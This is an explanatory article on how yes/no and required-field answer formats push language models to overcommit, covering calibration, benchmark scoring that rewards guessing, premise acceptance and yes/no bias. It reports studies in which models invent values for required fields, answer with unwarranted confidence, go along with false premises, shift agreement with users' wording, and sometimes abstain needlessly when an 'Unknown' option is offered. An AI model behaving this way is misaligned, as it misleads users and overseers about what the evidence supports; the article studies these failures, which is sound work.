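# When the requested answer format forces a language model to overcommit

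## What a format demand does to an uncertain answer

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request. Requests often come with a *format demand*, an instruction or technical constraint that fixes the format of the answer. It may require a yes or a no, a single word, one option from a list, or a value in every field of a form. A format demand does no harm as long as the evidence supports some answer in the required format.

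Suppose an administrator gives a language model a server log and asks, "Did last night's backup finish before the server failed? Answer yes or no." The log shows that the backup started at 2:00 and the server failed at 2:40, but it has no entry for the end of the backup. Older entries show that 55 of the last 100 backups took less than forty minutes. The model answers "Yes", and the administrator, now sure that a good copy exists, wipes the damaged disk.

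"Yes" was the better of the two permitted answers, but it conveyed much more confidence than the log supports. This is *overcommitment*, which means answering with more confidence or detail than the evidence available to the model supports. The request was a *forced choice*, meaning that it offered a fixed set of answers and no way to decline. An *escape option* would have helped. This is an allowed answer, such as "unknown" or "the log does not show", that asserts nothing false. A model that picks one is *abstaining*, or declining to give a substantive answer because the evidence or the question does not support one. The model could also have *renegotiated the format* by writing "Slightly more likely than not, but the log has no completion entry" instead of giving one of the two permitted answers. Whether it should do so depends on the stakes and on who or what reads the output.

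*Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses the term more broadly. It counts expressions of uncertainty as abstention and classes reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions. For format demands, it helps to distinguish hedging from abstaining because they have different consequences. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, consider a set of answers in which a model has a well-founded confidence of 60%. Abstaining on all of them avoids the 40% that are wrong but also discards the 60% that are right. Hedging keeps the correct answers and warns the reader that others may be wrong.

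### One word for 0.55 and 0.99

A model's "belief" about a yes/no question is shorthand for the probability it assigns to "yes". *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) calculates this by subtracting the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" and converting the difference, δ, into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−δ)). A difference of 0.2 gives a belief of 0.55, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99. The paper's main experiments use a commitment threshold of δ = 2, a belief of about 0.88. A model at 0.55 is well below that threshold, but when it has to answer yes or no, it outputs the same word as a model at 0.99.

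If the log instead showed that 99 of the last 100 backups finished within forty minutes, the answer would still be "Yes". A listener who takes a flat "yes" to mean about 0.95 expects such answers to be wrong 5 times in 100. If the model's beliefs match the real frequencies, the answers are wrong 45 times in 100 with the original log and once in 100 with the altered one. The listener is therefore much too confident in the first case and slightly too cautious in the second.

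A listener who knows that the answer was forced learns only that the model's belief in it exceeds 0.5. (If every belief between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the average belief behind a "yes" is 0.75.) Nobody has misled this listener, but they still cannot tell the disk that is safe to wipe from the one that isn't. Overcommitment therefore depends on what the answer conveys as well as on what the model believes. One prompt in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tells an unsure model to "give your best guess without indicating uncertainty". The researchers used it partly to sample answers and measure how much they varied, and knew the answers were forced guesses. If the same instruction were hidden inside a customer-service program, people would receive bare guesses without knowing the instruction was there.

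*MetaFaith* (2025) turns the mismatch into a score. It splits a response into N assertions and compares the decisiveness of each one (dec) with the model's confidence in it (conf):

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec − conf|

Decisiveness here is roughly the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. If a bare "yes" has a decisiveness of 0.95, it scores 0.60 at a belief of 0.55 and 0.96 at a belief of 0.99. The formula penalises too much hedging as heavily as too much confidence, but overcommitment covers only the cases where decisiveness exceeds belief. Because the formula rates only the wording, it gives the same score whether or not the reader knows that the answer was forced.

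*Calibration* instead compares stated confidence with how often the statements turn out true. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports a clear calibration failure in a model that the researchers had trained. Under a rigid output format, the model stated an average confidence of 84.0% across 409 answers but was right on 57.2% of them. The most capable models in the study kept their stated beliefs sensible but committed to answers that nobody could have known. Even a perfectly calibrated model can give confidence figures that don't help pick out its errors. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

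Asking a model for its confidence after a forced "yes" may not recover the 0.55 that preceded it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence in the answer on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and separately chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The reported confidence followed the choice to commit more closely than it followed whether the answer was correct.

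The 0.95 is only an illustration, but people do seem to trust model answers too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studies the gap between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. UC Irvine (2025), in its account of the work, reports that people generally overestimate how accurate the answers are. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied more on strongly worded answers than on weakly or moderately worded ones.

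When a format strips out hedges, how much the listener loses depends on how accurately those hedges marked errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), when researchers hedged exactly the responses that were wrong, acceptance of those responses fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones barely changed. When the hedges followed the system's own uncertainty instead, only 69% of the hedged responses were wrong. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that was no longer statistically significant, and acceptance of the hedged correct responses fell from 87% to 49%.

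### Error, lying and invention

Overcommitment is easy to confuse with other faults, and small changes to the backup log pull them apart.

Suppose the log does contain a completion entry for 2:31, but faulty backup software wrote it. "Yes" is then false, but the evidence supported it, so it is a plain error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives a human equivalent, in which someone tells a friend "I have a cat at home", unaware that thieves have just taken the cat. Yona and colleagues call the model's version an "honest mistake" and see more knowledge as the only remedy.

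The model would be lying only if the log recorded the backup as aborted and the model answered "yes" despite putting the probability of "yes" near zero. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false, which rules out lying. An overcommitted answer breaks a separate rule, against saying "that for which you lack adequate evidence".

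A model invents when it adds a detail it has no evidence for, such as writing "Yes, it finished at 2:31" about a log that contains no such time. A bare "yes" can overcommit without inventing any detail. The two faults overlap when a form requires a finishing time and the model makes one up, because the invented time is more specific than the evidence supports.

Overcommitment also differs from hallucination in that an overcommitted answer can be true. Yona and colleagues define hallucination as confident error, so a hallucinated answer has to be false. If a model says "yes" with a well-calibrated belief of 0.55, and the listener takes "yes" to mean 0.95, then 55 in 100 such answers are true but all 100 are overcommitted. Marking the answers right or wrong would miss the overcommitment in the 55 that are true.

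### The replies that a format shuts out

Philosophers and linguists had worked out much of this problem before language models existed. The standard vocabulary comes from Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's 1976 work on the logic of questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* summarises. A *direct answer* is one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question", whether or not it is true. A yes/no question presents its two direct answers in advance, and a question such as "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" presents three.

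A question also has *presuppositions*, statements that must be true for it to have any true direct answer. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting happened. Belnap and Steel call a reply that denies a presupposition, such as "The meeting did not take place", a *corrective answer*. Most theorists agree with them that it is not a direct answer. If no backup ran last night, the administrator's question needs a corrective answer, but the required format doesn't allow one. "Yes" would be false, and "No" would suggest that a backup started but was cut off.

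"I don't know" reports the speaker's own state without challenging the question's presupposition. Two classic theories of the meaning of questions, by Charles Hamblin and Lauri Karttunen, exclude it from the possible answers to "Who is coming for dinner tonight?", though the encyclopedia notes that the grounds for the exclusion are unclear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out that people routinely answer "I don't know" even when the question is about the world and not about what they know.

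So an escape option has to fit the problem. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how models follow changes in a character's beliefs, asked whether an event had changed the character's mind. Models were given either two possible answers or a third as well, which said that the available information was insufficient. Their answers varied with the wording and the options. The third option suits a story that leaves the matter open, but it would be a poor fit for one in which the event never happens, because the honest reply would be to correct the question's premise.

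Grice's account explains why the listener is misled. On his view, conversation is cooperative, and listeners presume that speakers follow certain maxims. The maxim of Quantity requires a speaker to be as informative as the exchange requires. The maxim of Quality, which includes the rules on belief and evidence already described, requires a speaker to try to say what is true. These maxims can clash. In Grice's example, A is planning a trip through France, would like to visit a friend, and asks B where the friend lives. B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than A needs, but A assumes that B is cooperating and concludes that B doesn't know the town and will not name one without evidence. A therefore learns both roughly where the friend lives and the limit of what B knows.

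A form with a box marked "town" makes that reply impossible. Whoever fills it in must either enter nothing, if the form allows it, and leave Quantity unsatisfied, or name a town and break the rule on evidence. Grice observes that a speaker who breaks a maxim quietly is liable to mislead, and a bare "yes" at 0.55 is a quiet breach. The breach is no longer quiet if the listener knows that the format left no alternative, because the listener then has no reason to presume adequate evidence.

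### How much evidence an assertion needs

Grice did not say how much evidence is adequate. The best-known answer is Timothy Williamson's, first published in 1996: "One must: assert p only if one knows p." One argument for it is that it seems wrong to tell someone with a lottery ticket flatly "Your ticket did not win" merely because the odds were terrible, however many tickets there were. High probability does not appear to be enough, and Williamson's explanation is that the speaker doesn't know the ticket lost. For a language model, this standard rules out the "yes" at 0.55 and arguably the one at 0.99 as well, because a record of 99 quick backups in 100 is the same kind of evidence as long odds in a lottery.

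The main rival to the knowledge rule requires justification instead. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey defend versions on which a speaker may assert whatever it is reasonable to believe. Suppose someone looks at a café clock at 4:35, unaware that it stopped at 4:35 several days ago. By most accounts this person does not know the time, yet "4:35" seems a proper reply to anyone who asks. Experiments on ordinary speakers' judgments first favoured the knowledge rule. Later ones, which asked whether an assertion was permissible instead of what the speaker should say, favoured justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Assertion* treats the question as still open but leaning towards justification. Some versions also require more justification when the stakes are higher. "There is no cheese in this curry" needs better support when the guest has a deadly allergy than when they just dislike cheese,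 and "Yes" needs better support when someone is about to wipe a disk.

Both rules may be too strict. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue that people properly assert things on weak evidence all the time, because they trade accuracy against informativeness. In one of their examples, Liam thinks it 55% likely that a friend will bring Indian food to dinner, and divides the other 45% among three other cuisines. When asked what the friend will bring, he says "He'll bring Indian", and this sounds fine. In another example, a game-show contestant admits to not knowing when the Seven Years' War began. The host says that guessing is the only option left, and the contestant answers, "The war started in 1760".

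If they are right, a flat answer at 0.55 is not always a fault. But in both of these examples, the listener already knows that the answer is uncertain. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that standards are low in talk about the future because everyone understands that little certainty is available. The administrator, by contrast, had a log that might well have settled the question, and the reply gave no sign that it hadn't. Even under a permissive theory of assertion, that "Yes" can be called overcommitted.

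Free text lets a speaker show which standard an answer is meant to meet. John Turri, whose proposal appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, ranks conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by how much credibility each demands. In ordinary speech, "I'd guess so", "yes" and "I guarantee it" mark the three levels, but a model restricted to "yes" or "no" has to use "yes" for all three.

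Other format demands remove other signals. A yes/no demand rules out intermediate answers and prevents the model from rejecting the question. A demand for a single cause leaves no room to name other causes or to say that nobody has established one. A one-word or very short answer has no room for the qualification that would make it accurate. A closed list may omit the true answer. A required field in machine-readable output must hold some value even when the source document contains none, and the next program to read it usually can't distinguish a guess from a fact.

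## Why models answer when they should not

Most format demands are only requests, though some software does block every output except the permitted ones. The model in the backup example could have written "the log does not show". It probably wrote "Yes" instead in large part because of how developers grade and train models. A model may also settle on an answer before it writes the reasoning that is supposed to lead to it.

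### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday. They told the model to reply with a day and a month, and only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, but the format did not allow an answer like "sometime in autumn".

Models answer when they should not partly because of *pretraining*, when they learn to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has rarely seen. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

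That explains why the model lacks the knowledge, but not why it gives confident dates. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI argues that such errors are avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of *post-training*, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, and because of the benchmarks (standard tests) that developers use to compare the resulting models.

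Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Even a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average. In the backup example, "Yes" would score 0.55 on average, while the more honest "the log does not show" would score zero.

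Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, a model that admits uncertainty will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but even there "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains invented details. Letting the model search for information doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

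The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it describes a test-taker that maximises its expected score, and real training may not closely resemble this. Kalai and colleagues reprint calibration charts for OpenAI's GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning (training that rewards high-scoring outputs). This fits their account, though other features of that training could have caused the change. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives more direct evidence that scoring matters, since models trained under different penalties for errors learned to abstain in different patterns.

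### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose a different scoring rule. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1 that the instructions state openly. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator on the right is positive, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which doesn't match its own formula. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

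| Probability of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Abstaining scores zero in both columns. The penalty therefore separates the "yes" at 0.55 from the "yes" at 0.99, which ordinary grading scores the same. Human exams such as India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties.

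But a penalty can change the answer only if the format allows abstention. Suppose the administrator's question still permits only two answers and a wrong answer loses 3 points. "Yes" has an expected score of −0.80 and "No" has an expected score of 0.45 − 0.55 × 3 = −1.20, so "Yes" is still the better choice. A benchmark that adopts the penalty but keeps forced choices would lower the scores of uncertain models without changing which answer has the highest expected score.

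Telling an existing model about the scoring rule may not be enough either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) stated the rule in the prompt and tested whether open models followed it. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that named an abstention reply and restricted the reply format raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which increases the penalty for a mistake, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already too high to rise much, but without the line, the same change lowered it by 5.5 points.

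### Format as a rule, abstention as a preference

A computer program can check many format demands. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to write fewer than 400 words. It also describes IFEval, a benchmark that applies this kind of check to 25 types of instruction across 541 prompts. Checking whether a log contains enough evidence for a "yes" is much harder, because it requires judging what the evidence supports. IFEval is also one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

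*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) suggests that this difference carries over into training. The hypothesis is that developers train format compliance as a hard constraint and abstention as a soft preference, so when the two conflict, the model follows the format unless its training specifically covered the conflict. Usman did not train any models to test this, but supports it by comparing finished models on questions that their source material could not answer.

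OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fits the hypothesis well. It invented an answer in 2% of trials when it could reply in prose and in 100% when it had to fill in a form with a required answer field. The input was the same, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference. In a related test, an instruction not to infer the missing information reduced invented answers in prose from 39% to 4%, but it made no difference to four of six models when the field was required.

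Usman also compares three of Anthropic's Claude models. The smallest, Haiku, refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials. Sonnet, a larger model, invented answers in 90% of trials, while Opus, the most capable of the three, refused in 39 of 53. Size evidently doesn't predict the behaviour, so Usman attributes it to choices in training. That seems plausible, but the comparison can't show which choices matter.

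Most of the other models had little tendency to abstain on such questions, so a required field had little to override and the hypothesis explains less about them. All nine of the smaller open models in the study invented answers in at least 65% of prose trials, and Sonnet did so in 98%.

There is also evidence that instruction training can make models abstain too often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to the options made models abstain on questions with a determinate answer. Accuracy on these questions fell by 19.8 points, although the models' written reasoning pointed to the correct answer almost as often as before. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models picked that word at nearly the same rate. Instruction training amplified the effect.

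This suggests that instruction training makes models sensitive to which answers are offered, so they guess when they have no option to abstain and sometimes abstain needlessly when they do. The evidence doesn't fit neatly with the idea that abstention is merely a weak preference.

### When the answer becomes fixed

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. If the format permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to choose with its first token. When the model can reason first, each new sentence could in principle change its answer, and researchers have looked inside models to find out how often that happens.

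In early work, *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how small models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and the researchers tested which layers determine the letter. They ran a question with the correct option at A, then with the same option at B, and copied one layer's internal state from the second run into the first. If the output changed from A to B, that layer carried the choice. In one 32-layer model, the decisive layer was the 24th, and later layers mostly made the chosen letter more probable.

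The researchers also replaced the usual labels, A, B, C and D, with letters such as Q, Z, R and X. Some models initially favoured the usual labels and switched to the permitted ones only in late layers. At least in those models, fitting the answer to an unusual format took extra processing. The researchers analysed only questions that the models got right, so the results don't show whether an unsure model chooses a letter in the same way.

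*When Does a Language Model Commit?* examines when a model settles on its answer over the course of a response. In its main task, the small model Qwen3-4B filled in a five-line template to work out whether the sum of four numbers was even, giving its verdict on the last line. The researchers tracked δ, the difference between the yes and no scores, before each token. They counted the model as committed from the point where δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, provided the preference did not flip again before the verdict.

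On average, the model committed to a verdict 17 tokens before giving it at around token 43. Across four versions of the task, the average lead ranged from 17 to 31 tokens. The template probably accounts for some of this lead, because its fourth line already states whether the total is "even" or "odd". A replication with stricter checks on the output found a shorter lead.

An early preference is also weak evidence that the answer is right. In the version with the 31-token lead, the model had to compare two sums and got about 16% of the comparisons wrong. It had settled early on eight of those wrong answers too. When the researchers altered the model's internal state to push δ in one direction, δ moved slightly but the final answers did not change, so the study doesn't establish what causes the commitment.

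The evidence on longer reasoning is more mixed. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. After the researchers filtered out brief flips, the answer changed in about 1% of questions about which software tool to use, but in 33% of multiple-choice questions and 76% of numerical problems.

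Much larger models show a similar split. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with *probes*, small classifiers that predict something about a model from its internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult science questions, the models showed more genuine reasoning, and their backtracking usually coincided with large shifts in what the probes detected.

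Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call an external tool, sometimes before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing that activity in the opposite direction changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The model then often justified the new choice in its written reasoning instead of resisting it. When a model answers "yes" and gives several sensible reasons, those reasons may therefore support the answer less than they appear to.

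Some decisions form later. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can abstain from acting, probes did no better than a text-only baseline through the first three-quarters of the reasoning. They scored at most 0.68 during that period, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, then jumped to 0.976 at the end.

Probes can also mislead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the moment just before the model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe correctly identified the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time, but a matching probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting only the next word. Another model showed the reverse pattern on a different task, so this result doesn't overturn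 the others, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model has settled on every answer a probe can read.

### Whether reasoning first helps

Reasoning before answering helps on problems that take several steps. Han and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B got 58% of a set of logical deduction puzzles right when it answered directly and 85% when it wrote out its reasoning. On their own synthetic puzzles, reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from chance, about 18%, to 51%.

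A demand for a bare answer can remove this benefit, because a model that must answer at once can't write out its steps first. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give the number, if it knew it, with no commentary. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. The models' training also differs, so the format isn't the only possible cause.

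Reasoning is less useful when the problem is missing evidence. The backup log has no completion entry, and longer reasoning won't add one.

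## Yes-or-no questions

"Yes" and "no" can both be poor answers for reasons other than a missing log entry. The answer may depend on an unstated condition, a key term may be vague or contested, or the question may assume something false.

| Why neither word fits | Question | Shortest honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is balanced or missing | Did the backup finish before the server failed? | "The log doesn't show." |
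| The answer depends on an unstated condition | Is renting better than buying? | "If you'll move soon, yes." |
| A key term is vague or contested | Is this server old? | "It's six years old." |
| The question presupposes something false | Have you stopped deleting old backups? | "I never deleted any." |

None of these replies is longer than five words, but a strict yes/no format rules out all of them. They also leave the user with different things to do. The administrator can look for another record of the backup, and the person choosing a home can work out how long they plan to stay. More evidence won't settle whether six years is old, so the reply gives the age and lets the user judge. The question about deleting backups needs a correction, because "yes" and "no" both imply that the deletions happened.

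A flat answer to a contested question also hides the disagreement about it. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person but saves five. It answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%. In another 26.1% of replies, it discussed how hard the choice was without picking a side, which a forced choice would not have allowed. OpenAI's o1-mini answered "yes" 99.2% of the time, although the moral question is still contested.

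Loaded questions can be harder to spot than "Have you stopped...?" Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked three models whether voters resented that the AfD, a German far-right party, opposed permanent border controls within the EU. The AfD supports such controls, but a Llama model replied that many voters were angry. The researchers also asked directly about each party's position, to distinguish models that lack the information from models that have it but still answer as if the user's false premise were true.

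Models often accept false premises even when they are free to correct them. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested about 13,000 claims in five tones, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, a smaller share than without it. The answer format was unrestricted, so it did not cause these failures. Reasoning also made the models more decisive. When the evidence was mixed, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed neutral in 18.5% of responses without reasoning and 5.0% with it.

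### A preference for "no"

When neither "yes" nor "no" fits, the phrasing of the question can determine which one the model picks. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with people. In the first study, with 285 participants, the models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did. The second study, with 474 participants, reworded dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and found that most of the models also favoured the word "no". A third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, gave the same result.

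404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the bias with the example of someone whose roommate needs help while they are on an important call. A biased model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help, and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. On average, people's answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points between opposite wordings, while the four models' shifts ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

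Post-training may cause the bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had the bias, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. However, this comparison covers only one family of models, and the results differ for factual questions.

Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open models from four families on simple factual questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. When the models saw only the questions, all four families were biased towards "yes" on one dataset, but three were biased towards "no" on the other. The instruction-trained versions were less biased on average than the pretrained ones. The bias can also depend on how a question is worded. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026)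 found a bias towards "no" on plain questions in all 48 combinations of model and language, but negatively worded questions reversed it in 19 of them.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also reports a preference for "no", this time on English legal texts. Five models chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void", and then answered a yes/no version, such as "Is this clause valid?" They answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent option, such as "void". Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

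Braun's published counts don't support the paper's conclusion that in English the models favour "no" whether the question is "Do you agree?" or "Do you disagree?" A consistent model would say "yes" to one of the two questions about each text, and so to half of all the questions. GPT-4o said "yes" 49% of the time, and the other four models did so 60% to 65% of the time. The yes/no format clearly changed the answers, but a general preference for "no" doesn't explain the change.

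### When "no" means "I don't know"

A model's tendency to answer "no" may partly reflect missing knowledge. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) sorted questions by whether a model's relevant knowledge was correct, wrong or missing. For questions from yes/no datasets, they offered the model a statement, its negation and "I don't know" in three different orders, and kept only the questions on which its choice stayed the same.

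They then posed each question in a yes/no version and as a choice between two full options. For each version they calculated Δ, the accuracy on questions whose true answer is "no" minus the accuracy on those whose true answer is "yes". The negative bias score is

½ (Δ for yes/no − Δ for full options)

Suppose a model gets 80% of the "no" questions and 50% of the "yes" questions right in the yes/no version, but 65% of each with full options. Its score is ½ × (0.30 − 0) = 0.15. Subtracting the full-options gap removes any general tendency to judge claims false, so the score measures the effect of having to answer "yes" or "no".

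The bias was strongest where the model had no relevant knowledge. In those cases, the score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. These models were therefore sometimes guessing when they answered "no", even though the answer looked like a denial.

An "I don't know" option reduced the bias in most cases, but it also led models to give up some correct answers. On yes/no questions that GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to answer, 55% to 62% of its "no" answers changed to "unanswerable", compared with 34% to 44% of its "yes" answers. On questions it could answer, it gave up 7% of its correct "no" answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, gave up 60% of its own.

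Asking the models to reason step by step made the bias worse in most cases. It improved performance with full options but had little effect on yes/no performance, and sometimes lowered it. Printing the choices as "(A) Yes (B) No" was simpler and worked better for three of the four models. It usually reduced the lean towards "no", although the question and its two answers were the same.

Bhatt and Ivanova correct the model's bias toward one answer without changing the question. They measure how far the model's average score for "yes" exceeds its average score for "no" on a sample where each answer is correct half the time. They then adjust both scores on new questions to cancel the difference. This brought the bias close to zero and raised average accuracy by 1% to 7% in relative terms. But the corrected model still answers every question, even when the evidence supports neither answer.

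### "Right?" and "maybe?"

People often ask a yes/no question by making a statement and adding a short tag such as "right?" In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job. Parikh instructed the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and tested both options in each decision so that a model's own preferences would cancel out.

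The models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 percentage points more often on average than with "Luna is the better choice, right?", and 103 of the 106 models agreed more often with the "maybe?" version. Part of the difference may arise because "maybe?" can be read as asking only whether Luna might be better. But when Parikh used "I should go with Luna" as the statement, which leaves less room for that reading, the difference was still about 21 points.

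Newer models tend to agree less when the user adds "right?" to a question. Compared with the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?", Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user added "right?" and 14 points more often with "maybe?". This apparently healthy resistance to users who want agreement depends on the phrasing. When users wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

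The plain question isn't a neutral baseline either. On average, the models said "yes" to 48% of questions like "Is Luna the better choice?" Also naming the alternative lowered this to 31%, while asking "Should I go with Luna?" raised it to 71%. The measured drop from "right?" therefore changed from 7 points to 1 and 17 points, respectively.

A forced "no" can also mean a refusal to choose rather than disagreement. Most replies were only "yes" or "no", but some included an explanation. A human coder read 47 of these longer replies that began with "no" and classed 24 as refusals or versions of "it depends". Since a bare "no" could have either meaning, Parikh measured only how often models agreed.

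### What rewording can show

If a model answers "no" both to leaving the call and to staying on it, the same facts can't have determined both answers. This reversal is good evidence that the answer was poorly grounded, provided that it persists when the questions are repeated and the two wordings are true opposites. "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" are less clearly opposites, because someone with no opinion could honestly answer "no" to both.

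Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used paired questions of this kind to test ten more recent models on moral dilemmas. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses an action when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" endorses it. Then

bias = p₊ − p₋ and stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 20% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Its bias is −0.7, strongly towards "no", but its stance is 0.1, slightly in favour of the action. Someone who asked only the first question would get "no" 80% of the time. The largest bias in the study was −0.91, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. Most of that came from the model favouring the word "no", and the rest from the order of the options in the prompt. Reasoning removed much of this bias, but it did not remove much of the negative bias that Song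 and colleagues measured.

Consistent answers are much weaker evidence. The model reading the backup log could answer "yes" to "Did it finish?" and "no" to "Did it fail to finish?" These answers agree, and both follow from the model's 0.55 probability that the backup finished, but both convey more confidence than the log supports.

A strong opinion can also hide a model's sensitivity to wording. Huang models the two probabilities as

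p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's stance as measured by numerical ratings, m is the pull of the wording, and s sets how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. Suppose m = −0.4 and s = 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it endorses the action 12% of the time under one wording and 88% under the other. If it strongly favours the action (θ = 1), the figures are 95% and 99.9%. The pull of the wording is the same in both cases, but it changes the answers much more when the model is undecided. A test made up of easy questions could therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

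Some biases don't show up in yes/no pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had a bias of −0.08 when it answered without reasoning, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B, and balanced the wording, the order and the meaning of the letters. With this format, the model leaned towards whichever option affirmed the question, by 0.42 out of a maximum of 1.

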